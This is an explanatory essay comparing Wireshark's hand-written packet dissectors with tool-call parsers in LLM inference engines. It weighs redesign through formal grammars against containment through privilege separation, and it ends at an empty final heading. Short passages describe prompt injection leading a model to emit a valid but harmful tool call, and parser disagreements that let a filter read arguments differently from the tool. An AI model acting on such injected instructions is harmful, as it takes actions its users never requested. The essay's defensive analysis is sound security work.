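# Packet Dissectors and Tool-Call Parsers: Whether Many Hand-Written Parsers of Untrusted Input Should Be Redesigned

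## How packet dissectors and tool-call parsers read untrusted input

Wireshark is a free program that network engineers use to find out why machines are failing to communicate. It records the packets that cross a network, or opens an existing recording, and shows what each packet contains. To do this, it needs a parser for every protocol it covers. A parser is code that turns a stream of bytes or text into structured data a program can act on. Wireshark's developers call a parser for one network protocol a dissector, and they have accumulated thousands of dissectors, most of them small and written by hand.

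Software that runs AI models now has a similar collection of parsers. A language model produces only text, so to look something up or run a program, it writes a tool call, which is a request in a set format for other software to run a named function with given arguments. A tool-call parser finds these requests in the model's raw text and turns them into structured data. Model families format their requests differently, and developers have mostly written a separate parser for each family.

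Packet dissectors and tool-call parsers both read untrusted input, which is data whose content may come from someone who wants the program to misbehave. One view is that using many small hand-written parsers for such input is a design fault that fixing bugs will not correct. The developers of OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, dropped Ethereal in 2004. Another view is that the bugs are an ordinary maintenance burden, and that a project can patch them as they turn up and limit the damage in the meantime with privilege separation or a sandbox. Privilege separation splits a program so that only a small part holds special permissions and the part that parses does not. A sandbox limits what a process can access if an attacker takes it over. Whether either view applies to software that reads model output depends on how the two kinds of parser work and how they fail.

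### How a packet passes from one dissector to the next

Network protocols nest inside one another. When a computer looks up the address behind a website's name, it sends a DNS message, which travels inside a UDP message, inside an IP packet, inside an Ethernet frame. Wireshark unwraps these from the outermost inward. Wireshark's *Packet Dissection* explains that every dissection starts with the Frame dissector, which handles details of the recording itself, such as timestamps. The Frame dissector passes the data to the Ethernet dissector, which decodes the Ethernet header and hands the remainder to the IP dissector, and so on down to DNS.

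Each dissector usually selects the next one using a number in the header it has just read. An IP header carries a protocol number, where 17 stands for UDP, and a UDP header carries a port number, where 53 normally stands for DNS. The sender of the packet fills in those numbers and can therefore strongly influence which dissectors run. A sender may be able to reach the parser for an obscure factory protocol even on a network with no factory equipment. Security engineers use the term "attack surface" for the code that untrusted input can reach, and Wireshark's includes much of its dissector collection.

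Wireshark's *Display Filter Reference* lists more than 328,000 fields in 3,000 protocols as of version 4.6.4. ASTERIX, a format for air-traffic surveillance data, has 12,583 of those fields, while the protocol of the old CVS version-control server has one. Wireshark's own line count from April 2026 shows about 2.9 million lines of C in the directory that holds the dissection engine and the built-in dissectors, out of 4.3 million lines in the whole project. The directory averages roughly a thousand lines per protocol.

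A loose group of core developers maintains the program, and a much larger number of outsiders have contributed dissectors. Open Hub (2025), which tracks open-source projects, counted 278 contributors and 3,393 changes in the year to October 2025. Many contributors want support for one protocol that matters to their employer. One was an intern at the network vendor Juniper who was writing a dissector for the company's own additions to a protocol. In *Request for Contribution Access*, a message on the developers' mailing list, Gilbert (2025) directed the intern to the contribution guide five weeks before the internship ended.

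According to Wireshark's developer guide, most dissectors are written in C11, a version of the C language, and contributors can also use the scripting language Lua. C does not check whether a program is reading or writing outside the intended block of memory. Wireshark's *Contribute Your Changes* describes most dissectors as single C modules that can go into "the big pile", but the maintainers generate some dissectors instead of writing them by hand, notably those for protocols with a formal description in the ASN.1 notation. Only a few people can merge a change. Wireshark's *Development/Security* says that patches come from people with different levels of programming skill, that few developers review them, and that the arrangement "won't change for several reasons".

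### What a wrong length field can do

Many protocols put a length field before variable-size data to give the number of bytes that follow. Suppose an item has a one-byte type, a two-byte length and then some text. The length field holds 4,000, but only 20 bytes follow it in the packet. A careful dissector compares the two numbers and reports a malformed packet. Without that check, it would copy 4,000 bytes from the start of the text, and the last 3,980 would come from whatever lies next in the program's memory.

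This is an over-read. Often it only puts garbage on the screen, though the garbage could include private data from memory. If the program reads memory that the operating system has not given it, the system stops the program and the user sees a crash.

Very large values of the field cause a different problem. A four-byte length can be as high as 4,294,967,295, and code that reserves that much memory before checking the packet requests about four gigabytes to hold 20 bytes. Wireshark's *README.developer*, the project's coding manual, tells contributors to make sure the data is present before reserving space for it, because the program may otherwise crash trying to reserve too much memory.

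A length field that is zero or very large can make a dissector reread the same bytes. When a packet contains a list of items, the dissector moves forward by each item's length to find the next. If that length counts the whole item, including its header, a value of zero leaves the dissector in place, and it reads the same item forever. Wireshark's *Creating Patches* lists this loop as a common mistake. Very large lengths can have a similar effect. If a dissector at byte 100 adds 4,294,967,290 in 32-bit arithmetic, the sum exceeds the largest number that 32 bits can hold and wraps round to 94, so the dissector moves backward to bytes it has already read.

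Subtracting the header size from an item's length can also cause errors. If the header is eight bytes and the length field holds 5, the text length comes out as −3 bytes, which becomes 4,294,967,293 if it is stored as an unsigned 32-bit integer.

Flaws that let input crash, stall or exhaust a program are called denial-of-service flaws. They are a nuisance, and may be serious for someone monitoring a network during an attack, but by themselves they do not give the sender control. A flaw that lets input overwrite memory can give the sender control. Suppose the dissector has set aside 64 bytes for the text, but the packet contains 200 and its length field correctly gives 200. Copying the text writes 136 bytes past the end of the buffer, over whatever the program kept there. The developers warn against this in the coding manual, and they reject the excuse that "the protocol ensures" a short text,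 since anyone can send a packet that breaks the specification.

Unlike an over-read or an endless loop, the overwrite changes data the program will later rely on. The 136 extra bytes come from the packet, and they may land on a value that determines which instruction the machine runs next. A sender who can arrange that has remote code execution, the ability to run instructions of their choice on someone else's machine. Many overwrites still end in a crash, because modern systems randomize the layout of memory and add other obstacles.

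Wireshark's developers make the same distinction in their advisories, published notices of security flaws. In the notes for the release after version 4.6.4, most entries read "crash" or "infinite loop". Four read "crash and possible code execution", and two of those concern the TLS and RDP dissectors.

Wireshark guards against the simplest case, a request for more data than the packet contains. Dissectors normally read a packet through a wrapper called a tvbuff, which checks every request against the data actually present. If a dissector requests 4,000 bytes when 20 remain, the tvbuff raises an exception, and Wireshark marks the packet as malformed or cut short and carries on. This check doesn't catch a zero-length item, which never causes a request for missing data, and it doesn't cover a 64-byte buffer that the dissector set up elsewhere. The developers write in their security notes that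 most of their serious bugs arise after a dissector has taken data out of the tvbuff.

A dissector also can't just refuse malformed packets, because people use Wireshark to diagnose faulty equipment and are often looking for those packets. The coding manual therefore requires a dissector to flag an invalid value and return cleanly. The project also asks contributors to try fuzzing, which means testing a program with large numbers of random or mutated inputs, to find cases an author did not foresee.

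### The path of a tool call

Two pieces of software stand between a model and its tools. The inference engine is the server software that runs the model; vLLM and llama.cpp are two widely used ones. The harness is the software around the model that reads its output, runs tools and returns the results. An example in vLLM's *Tool Calling*, part of that engine's documentation, involves one harmless function, `get_weather`, which takes a location and a unit. The user asks what the weather is like in San Francisco. Several programs then parse text in turn:

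1. The engine parses the harness's request, which contains the question and a description of `get_weather`, and uses a template to turn both into one stream of text for the model.
2. The model writes its reply. In one common format a tool call is an opening tag, the function's name and arguments in JSON (a standard notation for structured data), and a closing tag. If the model also writes out its reasoning, a reasoning parser separates that from the rest.
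3. The engine's tool-call parser looks for the call, extracts the name `get_weather` and the arguments `{"location": "San Francisco, CA", "unit": "fahrenheit"}`, and places them in a dedicated field of its response. The arguments are still a string of text at this stage.
4. The harness parses the response, then parses the arguments again with Python's standard JSON reader, looks up the function by name and runs it.
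5. The tool interprets the values. The function in the example only returns a sentence. A real weather service would have to work out which place "San Francisco, CA" is, and a tool that queries a database would hand its argument to the database's own parser.

The engine and the harness both parse the arguments, and nothing guarantees that they parse them the same way. When two components interpret the same bytes differently, which is called a parser disagreement, a check by one may be worthless because the other acts on a different interpretation.

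Even within a single engine, vLLM, the source code handles a complete reply differently depending on a setting in the request. If the caller has named the function, the engine passes on the model's entire text as the arguments. If the caller requires a tool call but doesn't specify which, the engine validates the text as a JSON list and rewrites the arguments from the parsed result. If validation fails, it returns no calls. In automatic mode, where the model may call a tool or simply answer, a model-specific parser searches the text for tool calls.

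For the first two of these settings, vLLM normally uses constrained decoding, which restricts the model at each step to tokens (the word fragments it writes in) that keep its output valid under a grammar. A grammar formally defines which strings are valid in a format, and software can generate a parser from it. In automatic mode, vLLM applies these constraints only if the caller marks at least one tool as strict and the chosen parser supports them. Otherwise the model generates freely, and the arguments may be malformed. When the constraints apply, vLLM's maintainers promise "a validly-parsable function call - not a high-quality one", so the model can still make the wrong call in a valid format.

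Tool-call parsers fail somewhat differently from Wireshark's dissectors. Tool-call formats mostly mark the start and end of a call with tags or brackets rather than byte counts, so the typical error is misplacing the boundary. vLLM's parsers are largely written in Python, which checks bounds automatically, so the 4,000-byte copy would produce a short result or an error there. llama.cpp is written in C++, which offers less protection. Slow or endless parsing is possible in any of these languages.

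Many parsing failures are silent. Wilson (2026), in *Your model isn't bad at tool calling. Your serving stack is*, explains that when an engine has no parser for a model's format, the call passes through as ordinary text, the harness treats it as a normal reply, and a voice assistant reads the markup aloud to a customer. Wilson writes for LiveKit, which sells a hosted alternative, but Red Hat's *Tool call parser type reference* lists similar symptoms for a mismatched parser, including failed extraction and malformed requests. The reverse error, mistaking ordinary text for a call, matters more for security because the harness may then run that call.

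The model generates all this text, but it still counts as untrusted because the model may have read a web page or email in which someone planted instructions for it to follow. This technique is called prompt injection.

### Why model families have had separate parsers

Rémi Louf's blog, The Typical Set, shows one request, a search for "GPU", in three formats. OpenAI's gpt-oss names the function in a message header and follows it with JSON. DeepSeek's models write the name after a special separator and put the arguments in a fenced block of JSON. GLM5 uses no JSON and puts each argument's name and value in separate tags. Developers set these formats when they train a model and have no shared standard to follow, so an engine's maintainers have to support whatever format the model learned.

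vLLM's maintainers note that the Llama 3.2 models emit no tokens to mark the start or end of a tool call, so the parser has to recognise a call by its structure. Their parser for Salesforce's xLAM models accepts calls in several styles, including bare JSON arrays, code blocks and tagged text.

Generic parsers can handle common output formats, but not every model's. llama.cpp's *Parsing Model Output* sorts most output into plain content, tool calls with their arguments in a single JSON object, and tool calls that list the arguments separately. But Louf reports that Google's Gemma 4 departed so far from the usual patterns that llama.cpp's developers stopped using their generic parser for that model and wrote a dedicated one. In vLLM, the step that turns Gemma 4's tokens into text removed the markers around the model's reasoning before the parser could use them.

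Each engine's developers write their own parser for each format, so ten formats and four engines can mean forty implementations. Louf, who runs the structured-generation company dottxt, favours a shared machine-readable description of each format. The duplication exists whether or not that is the right remedy. NVIDIA's *Tool Calling & Reasoning Parsing* notes "subtle behavioral differences" between the engines' parsers, and the developers of Dynamo, which coordinates several engines, responded to these differences by writing another set of parsers in Rust.

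Collections of tool-call parsers are much smaller than Wireshark's collection of dissectors, but they have grown fast. Leaving out shared code, vLLM had 13 tool-parser modules in version 0.9.2 and 28 in version 0.13.0. vLLM's maintainers invite users to contribute a parser if their model isn't supported, much as Wireshark's maintainers do for protocols. Newer versions of vLLM also include a common parsing engine, but in November 2026 the list of model-specific modules still had separate entries for DeepSeek V3.2, V4 and V4.1.

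## The case for removing or redesigning the parsers

Some would redesign the parsers, and others would keep them and limit the damage. A third position, which applies only to tool calls, is that text written by a model is a different kind of input, for which network parsing is a poor guide.

The best-known event in the case for redesign is OpenBSD's removal of Ethereal, as Wireshark was called until 2006.

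### Why OpenBSD removed Ethereal

OpenBSD's users install most outside software from the ports tree, a collection of build instructions that the project maintains. In 2004 a developer removed Ethereal from the tree and explained why in a note attached to the change. Ethereal's creator, Gerald Combs (2004), sent the note to the program's other developers on 22 August in *Harsh criticism from the OpenBSD folks*.

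According to the note, OpenBSD 3.5 shipped with "more than a dozen remote holes" in Ethereal, which the Ethereal team was fixing around the time of the release. Weeks later, people were still reporting problems to Bugtraq, a public mailing list for security flaws, and the team was answering them with what the OpenBSD developer called band-aids. The developer also complained about flaws that nobody had found yet, writing that "new protocols get added, and nothing gets done about the many more holes".

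Other records from that year fit this account. On 23 March, the security researcher Stefan Esser (2004), in *Multiple (13) Ethereal remote overflows*, reported buffer overflows in eight dissectors, including those for the routing protocols BGP and EIGRP. These are probably the flaws the OpenBSD developer had in mind. Karkkainen (2004), in *Security update*, submitted another round of Ethereal fixes to FreeBSD on 17 May. On 8 July, Crooks (2004), in *CVS commit*, recorded one more for NetBSD, because a malformed packet might crash the previous version or run code on the machine. When the same mistake appears in eight dissectors, the likely cause is how the project writes and reviews them, and fixing the thirteen overflows does not change that process.

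Developers of Fedora, a Linux distribution, also discussed dropping Ethereal that July. One of them guessed that it had needed roughly ten times as many security updates as the simpler packet reader tcpdump and its capture library combined (see the reply by Smoogen, 2004, in *nominate for removal*). Ethereal covered far more protocols than tcpdump, so the ratio doesn't show that Ethereal's authors were less careful. Another participant objected that a spotty security history would also rule out a couple of dozen other packages, starting with the mail server sendmail (see the reply by Miller, 2004, in the same thread).

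The OpenBSD developer did leave Ethereal a way back. Someone might "at least privilege separate this one day", and OpenBSD's position might then change.

Marc Espie, another OpenBSD developer, had made a narrower point on the project's ports mailing list on 21 July. Scott (2004), in the same thread as Combs, forwarded it to the Ethereal developers. Espie wrote that Ethereal's main problem was having to capture raw packets, which on Unix required running as root, the account with full control of the machine. A flaw in any dissector could therefore give an attacker that control. Espie proposed privilege separation, in which only the process that captured packets would run as root. He called this "about the simplest redesign that could solve ethereal".

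Espie's remedy changes the permissions dissectors run with but not the dissectors themselves. The removal note also objects to the steady supply of bugs, which splitting the program would not reduce. But neither developer asked for a new way of writing dissectors, and OpenBSD did not object to packet parsers as such. It had added privilege separation to its own copy of tcpdump by February 2004, according to TaoSecurity's *Tcpdump with Privilege Separation in OpenBSD* (2004).

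### Whether the fault lay with the maintainers

The harshest line in OpenBSD's removal note is that "it is clear the ethereal team does not care about security". This could be read as a judgment of the maintainers' attitude, implying that a more diligent team could have kept the same parsers. Combs read the word "band-aid" in roughly this way the next day, suggesting that it might mean fixing problems as they appear instead of looking for them in advance.

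Later events give this objection some force. OpenBSD packages Wireshark again, and openports.pl's *The net/wireshark port* lists version 4.6.4. The packagers warn that dissectors "have a long history of security problems" and explain that a separate program now handles capture. Most dissectors are still hand-written C. OpenBSD required privilege separation in 2004, and once Wireshark had it, OpenBSD could accept the program without redesigned parsers.

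Advocates of a redesign reply that attitude and architecture are hard to separate in a project like Wireshark, which has many contributors and few reviewers. A conscientious team can fix every reported overflow within a day and still merge a dissector the next month from a newcomer who doesn't know what an overflow is. The current design depends on someone taking the same care over each new parser, whereas a safer shared design would protect all of them, including those written carelessly.

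That argument is reasonable, but the removal doesn't prove it. The removal shows that OpenBSD's developers no longer trusted patching on its own for a program that people ran as root. Redesigning the parsers requires a further argument about parsing. In an August 2004 message that Scott quoted, Ethereal developer Joerg Mayer had already listed moving every dissector to a specification language among the project's options, though he expected the migration to take years.

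### The argument from formal languages

Researchers later built a general theory around a similar idea and called it language-theoretic security, or LangSec. *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) sets out the theory. It proposes treating a program's valid inputs as a formal language, which is a set of strings, such as those a grammar allows. The program should first recognise its input, which means checking whether all of it belongs to the language, and the rest of the code should work only on input that passes. The recogniser should accept every valid string and nothing else, and it should always finish.

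The length-field bugs described earlier show what this would achieve. Suppose a packet contains a list of items, each with an eight-byte header. An item's length field, *L*, counts the whole item including the header, and *R* is the number of bytes left in the packet. An item can be valid only if

8 ≤ *L* ≤ *R*

In those examples, the lengths of zero and 5 are too small, and the length of 4,000 with 20 bytes remaining and the huge value that makes a dissector move backwards are too large. One line in a grammar rules out all four, and a parser generated from that grammar applies the rule wherever such an item appears.

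A programmer can write the same test by hand, and careful ones do, but they have to remember it each time. A typical dissector reads a field, displays it and uses it to find the next one, so when it meets an impossible length it has already acted on everything before it. LANGSEC's founders say on the movement's website, *The Tower of Babel*, that the checks in such programs end up "scattered throughout the program" and don't match what the programmers assume about the data. Code in one function relies on a check that its author believes another function has made. Reviewers have to read the whole dissector to know exactly which packets it accepts.

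Wireshark already enforces half of the rule, the upper limit, in its shared tvbuff wrapper, but it leaves the lower limit to whoever writes each dissector. Most of the serious bugs arise after data has left the tvbuff, as one would expect if shared checks work better than individual ones.

A grammar helps less with the dissector that copies 200 bytes of text into a 64-byte buffer. It can exclude the oversized text only if the protocol limits the text to 64 bytes. Otherwise the packet is valid, and the fault is in the code that copies the text.

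Incomplete checks can also break a security guarantee without corrupting any memory. In 2006 the cryptographer Daniel Bleichenbacher showed how to forge RSA signatures that some programs would accept because those programs did not properly check the padding, the filler that brings a signed value up to full length. Sassaman and colleagues wrote a grammar for this format in which the padding must exactly fill the space left by the other parts. A program that checked the whole value against that grammar would have rejected the forgeries.

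### Why the format has to be simple

Recognition is possible only if the format allows it. Sassaman and colleagues rank formats using the Chomsky hierarchy, which orders grammars by how powerful a machine must be to check input against them. Checking a regular format takes only a fixed amount of memory. A context-free format can contain nested structures, such as brackets within brackets, so the machine also needs a stack to track which are still open. In a context-sensitive format, one part of the input can determine the structure of another part, as a length field does.

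| Type of format | Example | Can software always decide whether an input is valid? | Can software always decide whether two grammars define the same format? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | Placeholders in C's text-formatting functions | Yes | Yes |
| Deterministic context-free | SQL as PostgreSQL reads it | Yes | Yes |
| Other context-free | Programming languages in which an "else" could belong to either of two "ifs" | Yes | No |
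| Context-sensitive | Most network protocols, because of their length fields | Yes | No |
| Unrestricted | HTML5 combined with CSS3 | No | No |

In the last row, an input can amount to a program, and no general method can tell whether a program will ever stop. Sassaman and colleagues argue that testing and patching will never secure such a format, and only a "fundamental redesign" will. They conclude that designers should give a format no more expressive power than it needs, just as administrators give users only the permissions they need.

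This part of the theory doesn't apply to most of Wireshark. Most network protocols are context-sensitive, so a correct recogniser is possible for them, and the paper says that well-specified formats are mostly decidable. The theory doesn't show that a hand-written parser for an ordinary protocol can never be good enough. The paper offers proofs and case histories as evidence, but it doesn't compare the number of bugs in generated and hand-written parsers.

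The last column of the table matters when two programs read the same message. Sassaman and colleagues describe a flaw in the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. An attacker could request a certificate for a name containing a zero byte. The certificate authority read the whole name, which ended in a domain the attacker owned, and signed the certificate. Some browsers stopped reading at the zero byte, and the part before it was the address of a well-known payment company. Both programs handled ordinary certificates correctly, but the attack worked because they interpreted the zero byte differently.

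The paper's second principle is therefore that programs which exchange messages must parse them equivalently, and that designers should keep formats simple enough for someone to check this. The undecidability results rule out a single method of checking that works for every pair of grammars, but a person may still be able to prove that two particular parsers agree. The paper therefore overstates the results when it concludes that nobody can check equivalence in practice for complex formats. Generating both parsers from one grammar avoids much of the problem.

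This also puts them at odds with Postel's law, an old rule of internet engineering that programs should be liberal in what they accept from others. Liberal programs tolerate each other's mistakes, but each does so in its own way, so they come to interpret the same input differently. Wireshark has a good reason to be liberal, since its users often need to look at broken packets. A supporter of redesign could answer that it should still recognise a packet first, and show invalid ones as raw bytes with a warning. Users would then lose some of the detail they rely on to diagnose faulty equipment.

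### What this implies for tool-call parsers

Sassaman and colleagues wrote long before language models made tool calls, but their principles have fairly clear implications for an engine with one hand-written parser per model family.

Someone who holds this view would first ask model developers for a grammar that defines the format. Developers often supply a template and some examples instead, and the maintainers of each engine work out from these what their parser should accept. The parser then becomes the only precise definition of the format, so when two engines parse a reply differently, nothing shows which is wrong. With the shared format descriptions that Louf favours, every engine could generate its parser from the same definition.

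Some formats would fail the test even with a perfect parser, such as the unmarked tool calls of the Llama 3.2 models. If a user asks what a request to `get_weather` looks like and the model writes an example, the text may be identical to a real call, so no parser could tell them apart. The remedy is to change the format so that a reserved token, which ordinary text cannot produce, marks every real call.

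The same person would object to lenient parsers, such as vLLM's parser for the xLAM models, which accepts several styles of call. A lenient parser accepts calls that a strict one would miss, which makes the model look more reliable, but it also creates more ways for ordinary text to trigger an action.

Two parsers may also read the same tool-call arguments differently. If the arguments contain `location` twice, one JSON parser may keep the first value and another the last. A safety filter in front of the tool doesn't remove this problem, because the filter is another parser that has to read the arguments the same way as the rest. Sassaman and colleagues make the same objection to intrusion detection systems, which are meant to predict how another program will read its input.

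Their example of a better filter is Dejector, a tool for checking database queries. It takes a list of known good queries and reduces the database's own grammar until it produces only queries with those structures. A parser generated from the reduced grammar then rejects everything else. Several rival filters had used simpler approximations or a grammar from a different version of SQL, so they parsed some queries differently from the database. Dejector's accuracy ties it to one specific revision of the database's parser, which makes it harder to maintain. A harness that checked tool calls this way would have the same problem every time a tool changed.

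The argument still applies to parsers written in Python, even though Python protects against memory errors. Sassaman and colleagues point out that all the flaws they discuss could also occur in languages with built-in protections. A Python parser can misplace a boundary, or interpret the same input differently from another parser, just as easily as a C parser can.

The case for redesign is in one respect stronger for tool-call parsers than for Wireshark. A model's developers choose its tool-call format and can choose a simpler one when they train the next model, whereas Wireshark's developers have to parse protocols that other people designed, such as DNS and those used by factory equipment. Most existing tool-call formats are little more than JSON inside tags, which a generated parser could easily handle. Engines that use constrained decoding already have a grammar for the model's output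 and could also use it to parse that output.

A grammar can only determine whether a call is well formed and which function it names. If a model outputs a valid call to delete a file, the recogniser will accept it whether the idea came from the user or from a web page the model had just read.

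## The case for keeping the parsers and limiting the damage

People who would keep the dissectors admit that they contain security flaws. Wireshark's *Security*, a page of advice for users, acknowledges that the program is more vulnerable than most and attributes this largely to the job it does. In most programs, only a small part of the code handles data from outside, so reviewers can concentrate on that part. Nearly all of Wireshark's code handles such data, so reviewers would have to audit almost all of it and might still miss flaws. The developers say that automated inspections found fewer defects in Wireshark than in other well-known open-source programs, but that most of Wireshark's bugs count as security flaws.

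On this view some holes will always remain, and the practical aim is to make each one cost less.

### How Ethereal's developers answered OpenBSD

In August 2004, Combs shared OpenBSD's removal note, which dismissed the Ethereal team's fixes as band-aids. Ethereal developer Guy Harris replied within hours, asking what distinguished a band-aid from an acceptable fix. He reviewed seven flaws from two recent advisories and could identify only one as a buffer overflow, the kind he thought most likely to let an attacker run code. Four others came from mistakes such as an unchecked error or a missing check for absent data, and he was unsure about the remaining two. No single repair would have fixed them all, though Harris suspected that generating dissectors from a safer language would have prevented some of the team's bugs.

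Harris also disputed that capturing packets required root. On BSD systems, including OpenBSD, an administrator can let an ordinary user read the capture device. For systems that don't allow this, he suggested much the same split as Espie. He thought this was worth doing but of limited benefit, because the buggy code would still "run as you rather than as root".

Another developer, Joerg Mayer, called privilege separation itself a band-aid in Ethereal's case. An attacker's code would still have the user's permissions, which Mayer considered "not much better". A user could also fall victim without capturing anything, simply by opening a recording that contained a bad packet. In the thread that Combs had started, Mayer listed four options:

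1. Separate privileges on systems where capturing requires root.
2. Work out which coding errors allow attacks, audit the code for them, and build shared interfaces that prevent them, as the tvbuff does.
3. Generate all dissectors from a specification language.
4. Turn most dissectors off by default and review the ones that stay on.

Mayer doubted that the first option would do much for security. He proposed making Ethereal refuse to dissect anything while running as root, then turning off most dissectors, and then beginning the audit. Turning dissectors off takes little work, and it helps even against undiscovered flaws, because a packet can't exploit a parser that never runs. Wireshark later adopted a mild version of the root rule. According to its packaging notes, it displays a warning when someone runs it as root.

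OpenBSD's decision also caused some resentment. In a February 2005 message in Wireshark's archive, one developer wrote that OpenBSD's treatment of the team left little reason to spend free time getting back into its ports tree. The developer still thought privilege separation was reasonable.

### How Wireshark moved packet capture into dumpcap

Wireshark's *Privilege Separation* proposes dividing the program into three roles. The capture role would have whatever permissions the operating system requires. The dissection role would run as an unprivileged user, possibly confined to one directory, and a third role would handle files as the normal user. The developers considered splitting off capture the minimum and thought that splitting off dissection "would be really useful" as well, but they split off only capture.

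They also considered a simpler design with a single process, which would give up root when it started and take it back briefly to open the capture device. Harris objected that an attacker who injected code through a dissector could take root back in the same way. With a separate program for capture, the process that runs the dissectors never has root to reclaim.

The separate program is called dumpcap. A live capture now works like this:

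1. The user starts Wireshark from an ordinary account and asks for a capture.
2. Wireshark launches dumpcap. On many systems the installer has marked dumpcap "setuid root", which makes the system run it as root whoever starts it. On Linux two narrower permissions are enough, as Lekensteyn (2015), in *Priviledge Seperation*, points out.
3. dumpcap opens the network device and copies raw packets to a file or a pipe, without dissecting them.
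4. Wireshark, still running from the user's account, reads those packets and passes them to the dissectors.

In February 2007 a user sent the mailing list a patch, *drop privs in dumpcap if run setuid by non-root*, that would narrow the exposure further. It made dumpcap give up root as soon as it had opened the capture device, before reading any packets.

Wireshark introduced privilege separation in version 0.99.7, announced on 18 December 2007 (Wireshark, 2007). The release notes for that version state that most of the capture code has moved out of the graphical program, which nobody needs to run as root any more. Wireshark's security notes instead date the change to version 1.0, which Joe Marcus Clarke added to FreeBSD's ports on 1 April 2008. The later date probably comes from the project's plans, which made privilege separation a requirement for 1.0.

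Fisher (2007), in *Wireshark 0.99.7 feature explanation*, told a user that dumpcap had existed for a while and that the text-only version of Wireshark was probably already using it. The new step was to make the graphical program use it too.

### What a hostile packet can still reach

dumpcap is not a sandbox around the dissectors. They run in the main Wireshark process with all of the user's own permissions. An attacker who takes over a dissector can read the user's documents and the keys that log the user in to other machines, and can send them anywhere the user's programs can connect. The release that introduced the new arrangement also fixed nineteen flaws, including a buffer overflow that Esser had found in the SSL dissector. For someone who had been running Wireshark as root, the change meant that the next such overflow would expose one account instead of the whole machine.

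The developers also advise users to capture traffic with a small tool such as tcpdump or dumpcap, then open the recording in a limited account or on a dedicated machine. This protects the user's main account about as well as a separate dissection role would, but it relies on people doing it every time, including when a network is failing and they are in a hurry.

tcpdump's developers argued about the same gap in February 2004. One of them, Pekka Savola, thought it sufficient to switch from root to the user's account, since an attacker would then get only that account. Ogata (2004), in *OpenBSD work on Tcpdump privilege separation*, replied that the program should protect the user from a buggy dissector as well. Ogata wanted tcpdump to use chroot, which confines a process to one directory, wherever it could. A message on the tcpdump mailing list compared giving up root without chroot to locking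 yourself in the bathroom and leaving an intruder the rest of the house.

OpenBSD's version of tcpdump uses the stricter approach and splits into two processes when it starts (Acar and Madhavapeddy, 2003, *privsep.c*). One parses packets, and the other does the few things that need more permission. If root started the program, the parsing process confines itself to one directory and switches to a special account, `_tcpdump`, so it loses access to the user's files.

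Ordinary users can't set up that confinement, so when they run the program it relies on pledge, a later OpenBSD feature. With pledge, a program declares which broad kinds of operation it still needs, such as reading files or using the network. *Privilege drop, privilege separation, and restricted-service operating mode in OpenBSD*, by an OpenBSD developer, explains that the system kills the program if it attempts anything else, so an attacker can't try again.

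The helper accepts only a fixed list of requests, which gets shorter after start-up. While packets are arriving, the parsing process can request the local time, capture statistics and, unless the user has turned them off, name lookups. The helper opens recordings and output files only during start-up, using names from the command the user typed. An attacker who used a packet to take over the parser therefore could not make the helper open a file of their choice.

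Even this arrangement only limits the damage. In June 2002 Jason Thorpe objected that an attacker who escaped the restricted process in OpenSSH, the remote-login program that OpenBSD's developers maintain, could still do a great deal of harm. In *OpenSSH Priv Sep and Remote Exploit?*, de Raadt (2002) answered for OpenBSD that nobody writes such a clever attack in a day. People do write simpler attacks that quickly, and de Raadt had reports of three that appeared after the advisory. Containment therefore gives administrators time to install a fix. It also limits the damage from flaws nobody has found yet, which a patch can't do, and OpenBSD's developers had complained about such flaws in Ethereal.

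### On what terms OpenBSD took Wireshark back

The OpenBSD ports tree now packages Wireshark in a way that is close to what Espie asked for in 2004. The OpenBSD Handbook, an independent guide, lists Wireshark 4.6.9 for OpenBSD 8.0 and reproduces the packagers' instructions. The package installs dumpcap as setuid root, but only members of the `_wireshark` group may run it. People who only open recordings made with tcpdump don't need to join the group. The instructions end with a warning, in capital letters, never to run Wireshark itself as root.

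Neither the handbook nor openports.pl dates the return, but it probably came after March 2007, when Nikns Siankin offered users an unofficial OpenBSD port of version 0.99.5. Lee (2007), in *wireshark 0.99.5 OpenBSD port*, welcomed the port on the mailing list. If someone started Siankin's version as root, the whole program switched to a `_wireshark` account after opening the capture device, so its dissectors had neither root's permissions nor the user's. The official package protects the user less in this respect because its instructions separate only the capture. OpenBSD's packagers accepted a weaker arrangement for Wireshark than the project uses for its own tcpdump.

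### Whether many flaws mean much danger

Readers of LWN.net, a Linux news site, argued in October 2014 over whether Wireshark's remaining exposure mattered. dlang (2014), in *wireshark*, attributed the flaws to dissector authors trying to get useful information out of normal traffic and not thinking about someone trying to break their code. A reader called pizza added that most of the flaws were in a "long tail of obscure protocols" and that exploiting one would take a carefully targeted attack.

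Another reader, bronson, described the choice maintainers face when someone emails them a dissector that looks decent and they have no time to rewrite it or study it closely. Accepting it lets other people use and repair it, while refusing it means everyone who needs that protocol has to write their own, probably with worse results. In bronson's view, a large number of vulnerabilities did not imply a large amount of danger.

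Senders can steer packets to obscure dissectors, so a flaw in one may be as useful to an attacker as a flaw in a common dissector. This weakens the point about obscure protocols. Common dissectors have had flaws too. The 2007 release that introduced the dumpcap arrangement, for example, fixed bugs in the HTTP, IPv6 and SMB dissectors.

A stronger argument is that Wireshark users are hard to target. An attacker has to get a crafted packet into traffic that someone is examining with a vulnerable version of Wireshark. Even raven667, a reader who wanted a sandbox, thought this a poor way to break into a major network, although an attacker could improve the odds by reporting faults so that an engineer would investigate. bronson knew of no successful targeted attack on Wireshark, but that is weak evidence because a victim might never discover how the attack happened.

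malor (2014), in *wireshark*, replied that the program exists to intercept unknown data from unknown sources, and that people often turn to it first when they are investigating hostile traffic. malor compared it to a fire truck "that explodes if an ember falls on it". The comparison identifies a real problem with the argument from low odds. An engineer who opens Wireshark because of a suspected attack has already selected traffic that is unusually likely to come from an attacker.

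malor also believed that Wireshark needed root, and pizza pointed out that capture and decoding had long been separate. But raven667 had already explained why root was not essential to the danger. Network engineers' own accounts often give access to many other systems, so an attacker may need nothing more. Mayer's objection from 2004 still applied ten years later.

The remaining disagreement was about how much work sandboxing would take. raven667 argued that the project didn't have to choose between accepting and refusing a dissector, because it could run all of them in a sandbox or give authors a toolkit that prevented dangerous mistakes. bronson answered that Chrome's developers had put enormous effort into sandboxing their browser, were still working on it, and had far more resources. mathstuf thought a Linux feature that blocks unneeded system operations might be enough, since a dissector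 does little except read data. OpenBSD's tcpdump shows that the idea works in a small text-based program. Wireshark would also have to pass the results of thousands of dissectors back to a graphical interface, which is a larger job, though probably a much smaller one than securing a browser.

mathstuf also suggested hiding new dissectors behind a button marked experimental, much like Mayer's fourth option. dlang expected that most dissectors would never lose the label, so users would press the button to get anything useful. malor thought even that would be an improvement.

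### What containment can do for a harness

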